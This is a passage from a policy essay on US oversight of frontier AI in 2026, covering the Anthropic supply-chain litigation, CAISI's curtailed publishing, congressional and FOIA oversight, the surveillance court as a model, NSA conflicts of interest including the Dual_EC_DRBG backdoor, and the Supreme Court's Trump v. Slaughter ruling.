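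The case depended mostly on the meaning of "manipulate". According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that a supplier can manipulate a product without any bad motive, and that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation. It distinguished section 3252, whose reference to an "adversary" suggests hostility, so both courts could be right about their own statutes.

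The evidence of refusals looks weaker in Lin's account. In one well-known case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude instead of the government version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Lin also found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the limits in the military contract. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) criticised the D.C. Circuit for relying on problems that Anthropic had already fixed and on updates that Anthropic could send only in theory.

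The difference in wording does not explain why the courts disagreed on the constitutional questions. Lin found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that they had acted because the company refused a contract term. Lin saw no urgency that excused the lack of a hearing, but the D.C. Circuit accepted that the department had to move quickly, partly because war with Iran began within days of the dispute. Some of the disagreement comes from different facts, since Lin was judging a wider set of measures, including the ban on unrelated business. But I think much of it comes from how willing each court was to doubt officials' explanations.

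Section 4713 normally requires an agency to warn a supplier and let it respond before acting, but officials can postpone these steps if there is an urgent security need. Anthropic got to respond only after the department's decision, which the department reaffirmed on 3 June, three months after making it. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reported that Anthropic's rehearing request objected to the judges treating the missing steps as harmless because an earlier response would not have changed Hegseth's mind. If judges apply that reasoning widely, officials who are unwilling to listen will face less risk of being overruled for skipping a hearing.

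Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who also wrote the *Ralls* opinion, dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of "sabotage" and "maliciously" and concluded that Congress meant hostile or deceptive acts. She wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national-security threat, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

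The request for a rehearing was still pending in late November. Full courts seldom grant rehearings, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expected the D.C. Circuit to grant this one because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government replied that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That argument is hard to accept because two courts have disagreed about the same dispute and the ruling could affect any government contractor.

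### Buying and regulating

A government can refuse to buy a product for many reasons that would not justify banning it for everyone else. A court might therefore demand better evidence and an earlier hearing if a security agency ordered a worldwide shutdown. But if a model were helping criminals attack hospitals, officials would have a much stronger claim to urgency than in a contract dispute.

The cases also show that Congress can let companies challenge decisions in court even under a security law. Section 4713 sends challenges to the D.C. Circuit, where Anthropic could argue that the decision was arbitrary, lacked evidence and broke the required procedure. Anthropic lost, but three judges had to answer its arguments in public. A company that received an export-control letter could not make most of those arguments in court. The exemption in section 4821 therefore limits review more than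 the "national security" label alone does.

Both courts said they owed officials deference on security, but Lin checked the officials' stated reasons against emails, dates and conduct. Her approach works best when officials leave a written record and disclose it. It would be much harder to use against a classified NSA assessment, or against a telephone request that a company was free to refuse.

If training a model to refuse dangerous tasks can count as "manipulating" it, the Defense Department might exclude a developer for adding a safeguard to satisfy a civilian regulator. A court might treat a legally required safeguard differently, but the September ruling gives developers little reassurance. National Law Review notes that the same reading could apply to any software company able to send updates or cut off a customer that does not pay.

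### When a company wins too late

Lin acted quickly by the standards of federal courts. She blocked the measures 17 days after Anthropic sued, and her order took effect a week later. But the June export-control order kept Fable 5 from the public for only 18 days. Even if Lin had handled a challenge to that order on the same schedule, the model would have been available again before her ruling took effect.

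Measures that stay in force longer do more damage. Anthropic won a final judgment from Lin six months after Trump's announcement, but the judgment could not bring back the Defense Department as a customer, because the department had largely switched to other suppliers by then. MeriTalk's *Judge Questions Pentagon Evidence Behind Anthropic Supply-Chain Risk Designation* reported after a hearing on 30 July that, according to Michael, the switch was about two-thirds complete. A government lawyer told Lin that it would finish on 30 September, according to FedScoop's *Record ‘has gotten worse for the government’ in Anthropic dispute, judge says*.

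In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation of Anthropic, although it accepted that the company had evidence of cancelled contracts, departing business customers and billions of dollars in projected lost revenue. According to Mondaq, the court considered this harm irreparable because Anthropic cannot recover damages for it from the government. The court still thought the military's interests outweighed that harm.

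Anthropic easily survived its exclusion. In September the D.C. Circuit noted that the company's reported valuation had since risen above $900 billion. Its case is probably a poor guide for smaller developers. A company with one main product and a few months of cash might have to accept an unlawful order because it could run out of money before a judge ruled.

Civilian regulators can cause the same problem. Their orders often stay in force while a company sues, and a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could expire before a judge heard most challenges to it. But for a developer whose model may be out of date within months, the prompt hearing that the bill provides is worth more than a better chance of winning a year later.

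The government also has an advantage when several laws allow similar measures. In its dispute with Anthropic, it "only had to win once", as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer put it. Anthropic defeated the designation under section 3252, but section 4713 still required contractors to keep Claude out of their work for the Defense Department.

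## What Congress and the public can find out, and whom the public trusts

Few decisions about AI models reach a judge. To learn about the rest, Congress and the public depend on what agencies choose to publish and what outsiders can force them to release. CAISI, the main civilian tester, published less in 2026 as security officials gained influence over testing.

### What CAISI published

CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In late 2024, the institute and Britain jointly tested two American models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both tests are on NIST's list of the institute's publications, and anyone could read what the testers had tried and how the models had done.

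After Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, most of the models named in its published evaluations were Chinese. That September it reported security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. In November it tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking on hacking, programming, science and mathematics, and judged it the most capable Chinese model yet but still behind the leading American ones. It published a review of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. CAISI had completed 40-odd evaluations by then, and most apparently stayed private, although no one had yet told it to stop publishing.

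In May, CAISI deleted its announcement of testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Gold's sources said the White House thought the announcement would conflict with an executive order President Trump planned to sign. The deletion hid very little, since the full text is still on a press-release site. But it showed that the White House could decide what a civilian testing office put on its own website.

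The June instruction went further. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times, reports that in the week after Trump signed the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while they put the order into effect. Some officials saw this as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control over testing, and resented it because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Gold's sources later described a broader ban on CAISI communicating with the public or attending meetings with other agencies.

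Despite the halt, CAISI published a 21-page report on 8 July on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with hacking abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February. Later that month CAISI (2026) and Britain's AI Security Institute published a preliminary assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3. This appears to be CAISI's last published assessment of a named model.

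In November the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. That seems right for model assessments but too broad for CAISI's other work. CAISI helped write the incident practices of 16 October, and in early December NIST was inviting comments until 22 February 2027 on CAISI's draft guide to measuring "uplift", or how much an AI system helps someone do a task. Outsiders can therefore comment on how the government should test models, but they cannot read its results for any recent American model.

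### Letters from Congress

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June. Budd (2026) praised the NSA's expertise and wanted the agency to work with CAISI, but asked that CAISI be allowed to publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and let American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He also noted that the June order lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. Budd belongs to the president's party and supports the NSA's role, so his letter is good evidence that the objection to secrecy is not just partisan.

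Five Democratic senators sent a longer letter to six senior officials on 3 August (U.S. Senate, 2026). Its nine questions include what standards the administration uses to restrict a model, whether independent experts can take part in the benchmarking, and how a company can contest a decision. The senators also asked how officials record informal requests to developers to change a model. If an official makes such a request by phone and nobody writes it down, there will be no document to ask for later.

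One of the five was Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Although Warner can already receive classified briefings, he and the others asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August to ask for the specific justification for blocking CAISI's reports and removing its announcement, and requested a reply by 1 September (Khanna 2026). He cited reports that CAISI had also dropped findings on propaganda and censorship from its latest evaluations of Chinese models. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration had told CAISI to study this subject and publish the results "as appropriate".

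None of these letters appears to have received a public answer. In November the White House also did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI. Officials can usually ignore a letter from individual members, but a committee can issue a subpoena, and the majority party controls the committees. Democrats take over both chambers in January, so officials will soon find it much harder to ignore some of the people who wrote these letters.

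### Requests, audits and hearings

The usual ways of finding out what an agency is doing all work less well on national-security agencies, though some have serious limits with civilian agencies too.

| Channel | Civilian regulator | National-security agency |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom-of-information request | Must release records unless an exemption applies, for example for trade secrets or internal advice | Can also withhold classified records; a 1959 law lets the NSA withhold details of its activities |
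| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Can audit most of its work and usually publishes the results | Can audit some of its work, but cannot go to court for records of foreign-intelligence activities |
| Open hearing | Officials answer most questions in public | Officials can ask to answer in a closed session |
| Inspector general | Publishes most reports | Publishes some reports, often with large parts removed |
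| Closed session of an intelligence committee | Unusual | The main channel; members may not repeat classified answers |

The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit group, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents about the voluntary testing framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. Around the end of October, Cairncross's office told the group that it would not produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework is unclassified and Cairncross's office is not an intelligence agency, so officials could keep it hidden without either of the NSA's special protections.

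A request to CAISI could instead fail because it seeks companies' confidential information. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled that agencies can withhold business information that a company keeps private and gives the government under an assurance of privacy. Developers share their unreleased models with CAISI voluntarily, and much of what CAISI learns from them would probably qualify. Congress could deal with this by requiring a regulator to publish certain results. Britain and the United States published such results voluntarily in 2024.

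CAISI's position in government could also affect which records the public can obtain. Former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The Freedom of Information Act covers some White House offices but not those whose only job is to advise the president, so moving more of CAISI's work to the White House could exempt some records from disclosure.

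Auditors can find out more than the public because they can read restricted papers, as GAO did with the secret security standard for nuclear plants. Inspectors general have also exposed mistakes in secret work. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. The judges who approved the wiretap had not noticed them. But the Defense Secretary can stop the Defense Department's inspector general from examining intelligence matters, and must then tell Congress why.

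Members of the intelligence committees can learn more than almost anyone else outside the agencies, but they may be unable to do much with it. In 2011 Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall warned that the government was relying on a secret interpretation of the Patriot Act, but they were not allowed to say what it was. At an open hearing in March 2013, Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper replied, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly." Three months later Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents showing that the agency had been collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk.

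### The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had approved the phone-records programme. Congress created the court in 1978, after investigations found that intelligence agencies had spied on civil-rights leaders and protesters. The court is the longest-running American example of judges supervising security agencies in secret.

The Chief Justice chooses the eleven judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court from the ordinary federal trial courts. In a typical case, government lawyers submit a sworn application to watch someone they suspect of working for a foreign power. A judge reads it in private and can approve it, refuse it or ask for changes. The target does not know about the application, so nobody argues against it. If the judge refuses, the government can appeal to a separate court of three judges.

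The surveillance court's work became more like regulation in 2008, when Congress added Section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Under this section, the judges review the agencies' general rules for choosing foreign targets abroad, searching the data and protecting Americans whose messages the agencies pick up along the way, but they do not approve each target. The government must report violations of these rules, and the judges can demand changes. An AI court could similarly review how a security agency tests models instead of approving every test.

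The court has found serious violations, including these three:

| Ruling | What the court found | When the public could read it | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2009 | The NSA was automatically checking 17,835 phone numbers against new call records, but only 1,935 had met the required standard of suspicion | September 2013 | Four and a half years |
| October 2011 | The NSA was acquiring up to an estimated 56,000 purely domestic communications a year | August 2013 | 22 months |
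| April 2022 | The FBI had improperly searched surveillance data more than 278,000 times | May 2023 | 13 months |

The improper FBI searches included one that covered about 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

Secret review by the court can correct an agency. In 2009 Judge Reggie Walton made the NSA get approval for almost every search of the call records, and after Judge John Bates's 2011 ruling the NSA changed its procedures and deleted older data. Critics call the court a rubber stamp because it refused only 11 of more than 33,900 applications between 1979 and 2012, but that figure leaves out applications that changed after a judge objected. When the court counted these for three months in 2013, they made up about a quarter of the total.

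Court oversight depends heavily on the agency's honesty. The judges had no inspectors of their own, and they learned of the 2009 and 2011 problems because the government reported them. In 2009, when the call-records programme had been running under the court's orders for almost three years, Walton found that the NSA had broken its privacy rules so often that this part of the system had "never functioned effectively". In 2011, Bates wrote that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major programme for the third time in less than three years.

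The secrecy also kept people with good arguments out of court. The surveillance court repeatedly renewed the phone-records programme from 2006. After the leak, the American Civil Liberties Union could challenge the programme in an ordinary court, and in May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that Congress had never authorised it. A month later Congress passed a law ending the bulk collection. The law also told the surveillance court to appoint outside lawyers in cases that raise important new questions, unless the judges think it inappropriate, and required the government to consider releasing the court's significant opinions. That requirement may partly explain why the wait for the 2022 ruling was shorter.

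A court for AI decisions would have a big advantage over one that approves wiretaps, which has to keep the suspected spy out of the proceedings. An AI developer usually knows that the government is testing its model, so the court wouldn't need to exclude it. But if the public still had to wait 13 months for the ruling, the model would probably be out of date before outsiders could judge whether the decision was right.

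### Unclassified summaries and classified annexes

There is a reasonable case for keeping test results secret. If testers reported publicly that an unreleased model was exceptionally good at breaking into power stations, they would help attackers and show foreign spies which model to steal. An adversary who reads ten harmless-looking summaries may also be able to work out where the government's tests are weak. Developers may also be less willing to hand over a model if they expect a damaging report.

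The usual reply is that officials can publish the main findings and put the dangerous details in a classified annex. Congress does this on closely related subjects. On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) released a joint report on Chinese AI models with findings, recommendations and two public annexes, one of them about Z.ai's predecessor, Zhipu, and the Chinese military's cyber force. The report also has a classified annex.

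For Larkspur, the imaginary developer from earlier sections, a public summary could give the model's name, the test dates and the kinds of danger the testers examined. It could also show whether the safeguards were on, whether the model raised serious concern, and whether Larkspur had fixed the problem. The annex would hold the prompts, the targets, the software flaws and any intelligence about who might exploit them. Officials could delay the summary for a few weeks while Larkspur made repairs.

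CAISI's record supports this reply. According to the passage Khanna quotes, the assessment of Kimi K3 found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. Moonshot was about to release the model's weights, after which the flaw could not be fixed. If officials could safely publish that finding, it is hard to see why they could not publish a similar summary for a closed American model whose developer had already fixed the flaw. The reason for the difference may be commercial, since American companies benefit from a bad report on a Chinese model but not from one on an American model.

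The bigger problem with summaries is that the agency decides what to leave out. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies produced a secret estimate of Iraq's weapons and a public white paper based on it. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that the white paper had dropped many of the secret version's caveats, which made the judgements look more certain than they were. An agency summarising evidence about AI could exaggerate a danger to justify an order, or play one down to help a favoured company.

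Someone with access to both the public summaries and the classified annexes therefore needs to compare them. GAO or an inspector general could do this for a sample of reports each year and say publicly whether the summaries were fair. This would take some staff time but could be done without releasing the annexes. The check would also be useful for a civilian tester such as CAISI, which uses classified information too.

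### Whom people trust to oversee AI

In an early and much-cited survey, conducted in June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT, the polling company YouGov asked 2,000 American adults how much confidence they had in various groups to develop AI in the best interests of the public. Zhang and Dafoe, in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), reported that about half had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in the US military, and about the same share in university researchers. People had slightly less confidence in intelligence agencies and technology companies. Because the question was about building AI, the results don't show whom people would trust to police the companies that build it.

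More recent polls ask about oversight more directly. Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults between 25 April and 5 May 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, the think tank where Martijn Rasser works. Asked who should test the safety of AI systems, 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% the companies themselves. Respondents could pick more than one answer, so many probably wanted experts and officials to work together. The result fits the designs with outside auditors better than testing by the NSA alone, but a civilian agency that relied only on its own staff might not satisfy these respondents either.

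*How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a Pew Research Center survey conducted in 25 countries in the first half of 2025, found that 44% of Americans trusted their own country to regulate the use of AI effectively and 47% did not. Republicans, whose party held the White House, were more likely to trust it than Democrats, by 54% to 36%. Across the 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. These results give some support to Hickok's doubts about whether foreign governments would accept the NSA's word on a model, although Pew did not ask about the NSA.

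None of these polls offered a choice between a security agency and a civilian regulator. They also came before Mythos, the June export-control order and the break-in at Hugging Face, any of which could have changed people's minds. In a useful new poll, pollsters would describe both kinds of body without naming the president, say whether their decisions would be public, and ask separately about hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. Many people may want the NSA to deal with foreign hackers and a civilian inspector to deal with careless companies.

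### Trust and legitimacy

A poll can measure trust, the belief that an institution will do its job well and honestly, but not lawful authority, which legitimacy also requires. In Gallup's national telephone poll of June 2025, 62% of adults had "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence in the military, while 10% had that much in Congress. Congress is still the body that can lawfully give an AI regulator the power to make companies comply, and public confidence in the military gives the NSA no authority over AI developers.

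An institution can also keep people's trust because they do not know what it is doing. Before June 2013 most Americans did not know the NSA was collecting their phone records, so they could neither object nor consent. It turned out that Congress had not authorised the programme either. If the NSA is now holding back dangerous models, as VandeHei reported, most people have no way to tell whether they should be grateful or angry about what it is blocking.

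A civilian agency can still keep its work secret, as CAISI has done with most of its results. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that decisions of such public consequence "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye". A regulator that explained its decisions would sometimes lose public confidence because people would see its mistakes, but they would also have a reason to trust it that did not depend on which party held the White House.

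## Conflicting missions and political control

An agency that explains its decisions well can still avoid decisions that would hurt its other work. The NSA spies on foreign governments, and the best AI models could make it better at that. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, exists largely to help American business. The president can also dismiss the leaders of both.

### The NSA as tester and customer

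The NSA's director decides which models the June order covers, and the NSA itself uses such models. Defense One, citing the New York Times, reported in August that the agency was trying out versions of Anthropic's Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the models could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* reports that David Imbordino, who heads the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, hopes AI will help analysts get through intercepted data much faster. His directorate both collects intelligence and defends networks.

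Suppose the NSA tests a model from Larkspur, the imaginary developer, and the model finds a serious flaw in software that American hospitals and the Chinese military both use. The NSA's cyber-defense staff would want to warn the software's maker, while its hackers might want to keep the flaw secret. Officials from several agencies meet to decide such cases, but they can make serious mistakes. The NSA kept one Windows flaw secret for years and reportedly told Microsoft only after someone had stolen the tool for exploiting it. In May 2017 attackers used that tool to lock computers around the world, including many in British hospitals.

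The NSA's interest in the models could distort its ratings in either direction. A "covered" label comes with an invitation to hand the model over early, so an agency that wants early access has a reason to apply the label generously. But an agency that relies on a developer's model has a reason to be lenient about that developer's mistakes. No public evidence shows the NSA doing either. In June it reportedly pressed for emergency controls on Anthropic, and parts of the agency then lost access to Mythos 5. So it may be willing to support a restriction that works against its own interests, unless it didn't foresee losing access.

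The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, has a plainer conflict because it buys from the companies it may restrict. In July 2025 it gave Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements as large as Anthropic's. Its supply-chain designation of Anthropic arose from a dispute over contract terms, so a developer that rejected such terms could reasonably question the motive for any later safety finding.

Officials also move between buying technology and overseeing it. In November President Trump made Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, acting national cyber director. The previous director helped run the testing programme. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies Tapped as Acting White House Cyber Director* reports that at the Pentagon she had signed a $9.7 billion agreement with Dell covering Microsoft software and services, and another worth nearly $7 billion with Oracle. It was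 unclear whether she would keep her Pentagon job. If she did, she would be buying from Microsoft while helping to oversee the testing of its models.

### The NSA and encryption standards

The NSA has been in a similar position before. In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian office in the Commerce Department, asked for an encryption method that businesses and civilian agencies could use. IBM submitted one. The Bureau had little expertise in codes, so it asked the NSA to check the design.

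According to its own declassified history, the NSA asked IBM to shorten the key, the secret number that unlocks a message, from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so an attacker had 256 times fewer to try than with 64 bits. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University estimated that a $20 million machine could find any key within a day. Few organisations other than an intelligence agency would have built one in the 1970s. The National Bureau of Standards adopted the design anyway in 1977, as the Data Encryption Standard.

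Critics also suspected, wrongly, that the tables the method uses to scramble data hid a weakness, because IBM and the NSA would not explain how they had chosen them. In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful new way of attacking such methods and found that the standard resisted it surprisingly well. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, revealed in 1994 that IBM had known about the attack in 1974, had designed the tables to withstand it, and had kept quiet after talking to the NSA. The NSA's history says the agency helped strengthen the tables. The agency therefore protected Americans against an attack that outside researchers had not yet discovered, but left the standard open to the attack that it was itself best able to afford.

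In 1984 President Reagan gave the NSA a leading role in protecting government computers, including some that held only unclassified information. Members of Congress did not want a spy agency supervising civilian computers. The Computer Security Act of 1987 gave the National Bureau of Standards, soon renamed NIST, the job of writing security standards for unclassified federal systems, with technical advice from the NSA. NIST had the legal authority but far fewer cryptographers than the NSA. In 1989 the two agencies set up a joint working group, with three members from each, to review proposals before the public saw them. Critics told Congress that this gave the NSA back much of the influence the Act had taken away.

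The danger of that dependence became clear with Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the NSA had developed and NIST approved in 2006. Encryption programs need random numbers to make keys, and anyone who can predict the numbers can usually work out the keys. The generator used two published points on a mathematical curve, P and Q, and worked roughly like this:

1. **Output.** The generator holds a secret number, *s*. It multiplies Q by *s* and releases most of the result as its "random" output.
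2. **Next secret.** It multiplies P by *s* to get its next secret number.
3. **The weakness.** Normally nobody can get from the output to the next secret. But whoever chose the points could have made P by multiplying Q by a number of their own, *d*. Then *s*P equals *d* times *s*Q, so that person could multiply the output by *d* and get the next secret.
4. **The attack.** The generator holds back 16 bits of each output, so the attacker has to try about 65,000 possibilities, which takes a computer very little time. After that, the attacker can predict every later number.

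Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out this weakness at a conference in August 2007, but NIST left the generator in its standard. In September 2013 the New York Times reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the NSA had planted the weakness. The NSA has never admitted this, and nobody has published *d*. The weakness also endangered American products. In 2015 Juniper Networks found unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers worked out that someone had replaced Q with a point of their own.

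Within days of the 2013 report, NIST advised people to stop using the generator, and later removed it from the standard. NIST also asked outside experts to review its procedures. In July 2014 they recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. NIST then adopted rules that included a requirement to disclose the NSA's contributions to its standards.

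This history doesn't clearly favor civilian control. NIST was in charge in 2006 and still ignored a public warning for six years. CAISI has a small staff and could become just as dependent on the NSA's view of a model. But the two Microsoft researchers could find the problem because NIST had published the standard, and no outsider can check the classified AI benchmark in the same way. The June order also reverses the 1987 arrangement, since the NSA now helps lead the work and officials only have to consult NIST's parent department.

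In December 2013, a review group appointed by President Obama recommended moving the NSA's defensive staff into a separate agency. Instead, the NSA merged them with its intelligence collectors in 2016.

### Civilian regulators and the industries they promote

Civilian agencies can have a comparable conflict. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute CAISI in 2025, he said it would "evaluate and enhance US innovation", according to Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*. He also complained that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. An agency told to enhance US innovation has a reason to play down a flaw it finds in an American model, particularly if a Chinese competitor would benefit from the news.

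Congress can take away a regulator's duty to promote the industry it oversees, as it did when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission. It removed the Federal Aviation Administration's duty to promote aviation in 1996, after a ValuJet crash in Florida killed 110 people. But the agency still relied on manufacturers' knowledge. Two decades later, it let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people.

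The economist George Stigler explained in 1971 why regulatory capture is common. A rule may cost a few companies a lot while giving each member of the public only a small benefit, so the companies put far more effort into influencing the regulator than the public does. Frontier AI developers fit this pattern, and they are also the most likely next employers of people who are good at testing models.

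The clearest examples of officials seeking jobs with companies they oversee come from older industries. In 2010 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that a federal inspector had inspected one company's offshore oil platforms four times while negotiating a job with it. Federal law already bars officials from working on a matter that affects a company with which they are discussing a job. A large agency can reassign the case, but if two of CAISI's testers had to stay away from Anthropic's models, CAISI might have few people left who could test them.

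Security officials also move between government and the technology industry. Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Thomas Lind, who advised the national cyber director on policy, left that job in June 2026 and joined OpenAI in October, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Replaces Cyber Chief as Stephen Miller Reportedly Pushes Him Out*. In the other direction, Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, security chief of the software company Palantir, to run CISA (CyberScoop's *Trump picks Palantir’s LoSapio to head CISA*). These moves are not evidence of misconduct, but they make it hard to argue that a security agency would be immune to capture by industry.

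The civilian agency's conflict of missions is probably easier to resolve. Congress could remove promoting innovation from CAISI's mission and still have a working test centre, but it could not remove intelligence collection from the NSA's mission without abolishing most of the agency.

### CAISI's directors and the White House

CAISI had two directors in quick succession in 2026, and officials give different accounts of why each left. Collin Burns had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to MeriTalk, The Washington Post reported that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. A Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times said that some officials blamed the administration's feud with the company. According to Commerce, as reported in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), Burns was still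 completing the formalities of joining when the department "decided to move in a different direction" and chose Chris Fall.

Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary, although in April the department had announced him simply as "the next Director". Arvind Raman, who had become head of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting director. Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but in November the Associated Press reported that CAISI still didn't have one.

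CAISI's chain of command changed as well. Reuters, citing The Information, reported in October that about six months earlier Lutnick had invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and then national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help him manage CAISI. The three senior CAISI officials whom the administration planned to move to the White House would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with Commerce had made the move necessary.

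In November, two former officials revealed to the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others expect the arrangement to bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money, which it badly needs. Both could be right, but an informal arrangement may leave no record of who changed a finding.

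No law prevents any of this, because CAISI has no statute of its own to protect its director. Congress used to have a standard way of protecting the heads of agencies it wanted to keep independent of the president.

### From *Humphrey's Executor* to *Trump v. Slaughter*

In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a conservative member of the FTC, because he wanted someone more sympathetic to his economic programme. The law allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Roosevelt alleged none of these. Humphrey contested the firing, and after he died his estate pursued the case to recover his pay.

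The Supreme Court ruled for the estate in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). Nine years earlier, in a case about a postmaster, it had held that presidents may dismiss executive officers, but the justices reasoned that the FTC was different because its work resembled that of a legislature and a court. Congress later created many commissions with similar protection from dismissal.

The Court began to narrow the exception in 2010, when it struck down part of the protection for the board that inspects company auditors. In 2020 it ruled that the president could fire the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will. In March 2025, Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower court.

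On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives the executive power to one person, so anyone who uses that power must answer to the president and be removable at will. He held that the FTC does executive work when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them. He also argued that agencies independent of the president are still subject to politics, because Congress gains influence over them, and that voters need to know whom to blame.

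Justice Sonia Sotomayor and the other two liberal justices dissented. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), her main points were that the Constitution does not mention removal, that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887, and that the majority did not properly explain why the Federal Reserve, the central bank, should be an exception.

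The Court also decided *Trump v. Cook*, a case about the Federal Reserve, that day. The Congressional Research Service reads it as upholding the Fed governors' protection from being fired. The National Constitution Center describes a narrower ruling, that Trump had not given a governor the chance to argue her case before firing her. Either way, the Fed's protection rests on a history going back to the country's first national banks, and an AI agency would have no such history.

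### What Congress could still create

After *Slaughter*, Congress can still create an AI commission with several members and fixed terms, but the president can fire any of them before their terms end. That defeats much of the purpose of the fixed, staggered terms that Martin Rasser proposed. Wilf-Townsend (2026) concluded in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* that the ruling takes an independent federal AI agency "off the table". That is right for any agency that can make companies comply. The ruling makes no difference to the FRONTIER Act, which would not protect its officials from dismissal.

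Some writers think the end of agency independence changes little. Tech Policy Press points out that presidents could always fire the heads of the Environmental Protection Agency and the workplace-safety agency, and both have enforced safety law for decades. Transformer's *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one* argues that independence was always partly an illusion, because commissioners who defied a president risked their careers. But the old system let commissioners from the other party stay in office, read the files and publish dissents. If the FTC dropped its inquiry into one AI company and pursued another, one of them could have told the public why. The FTC's chairman now sits on a task force that reports to the president.

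According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress could still require a minimum number of members present, or more than a simple majority, before a commission acts. An AI commission might need at least one vote from each party to restrict a model, which would make it harder to single out a company for political reasons. But that requirement would also slow emergency orders, and a president could stop the commission from acting by firing enough members. The National Labor Relations Board could not decide cases for most of 2025 after Trump fired one of its members.

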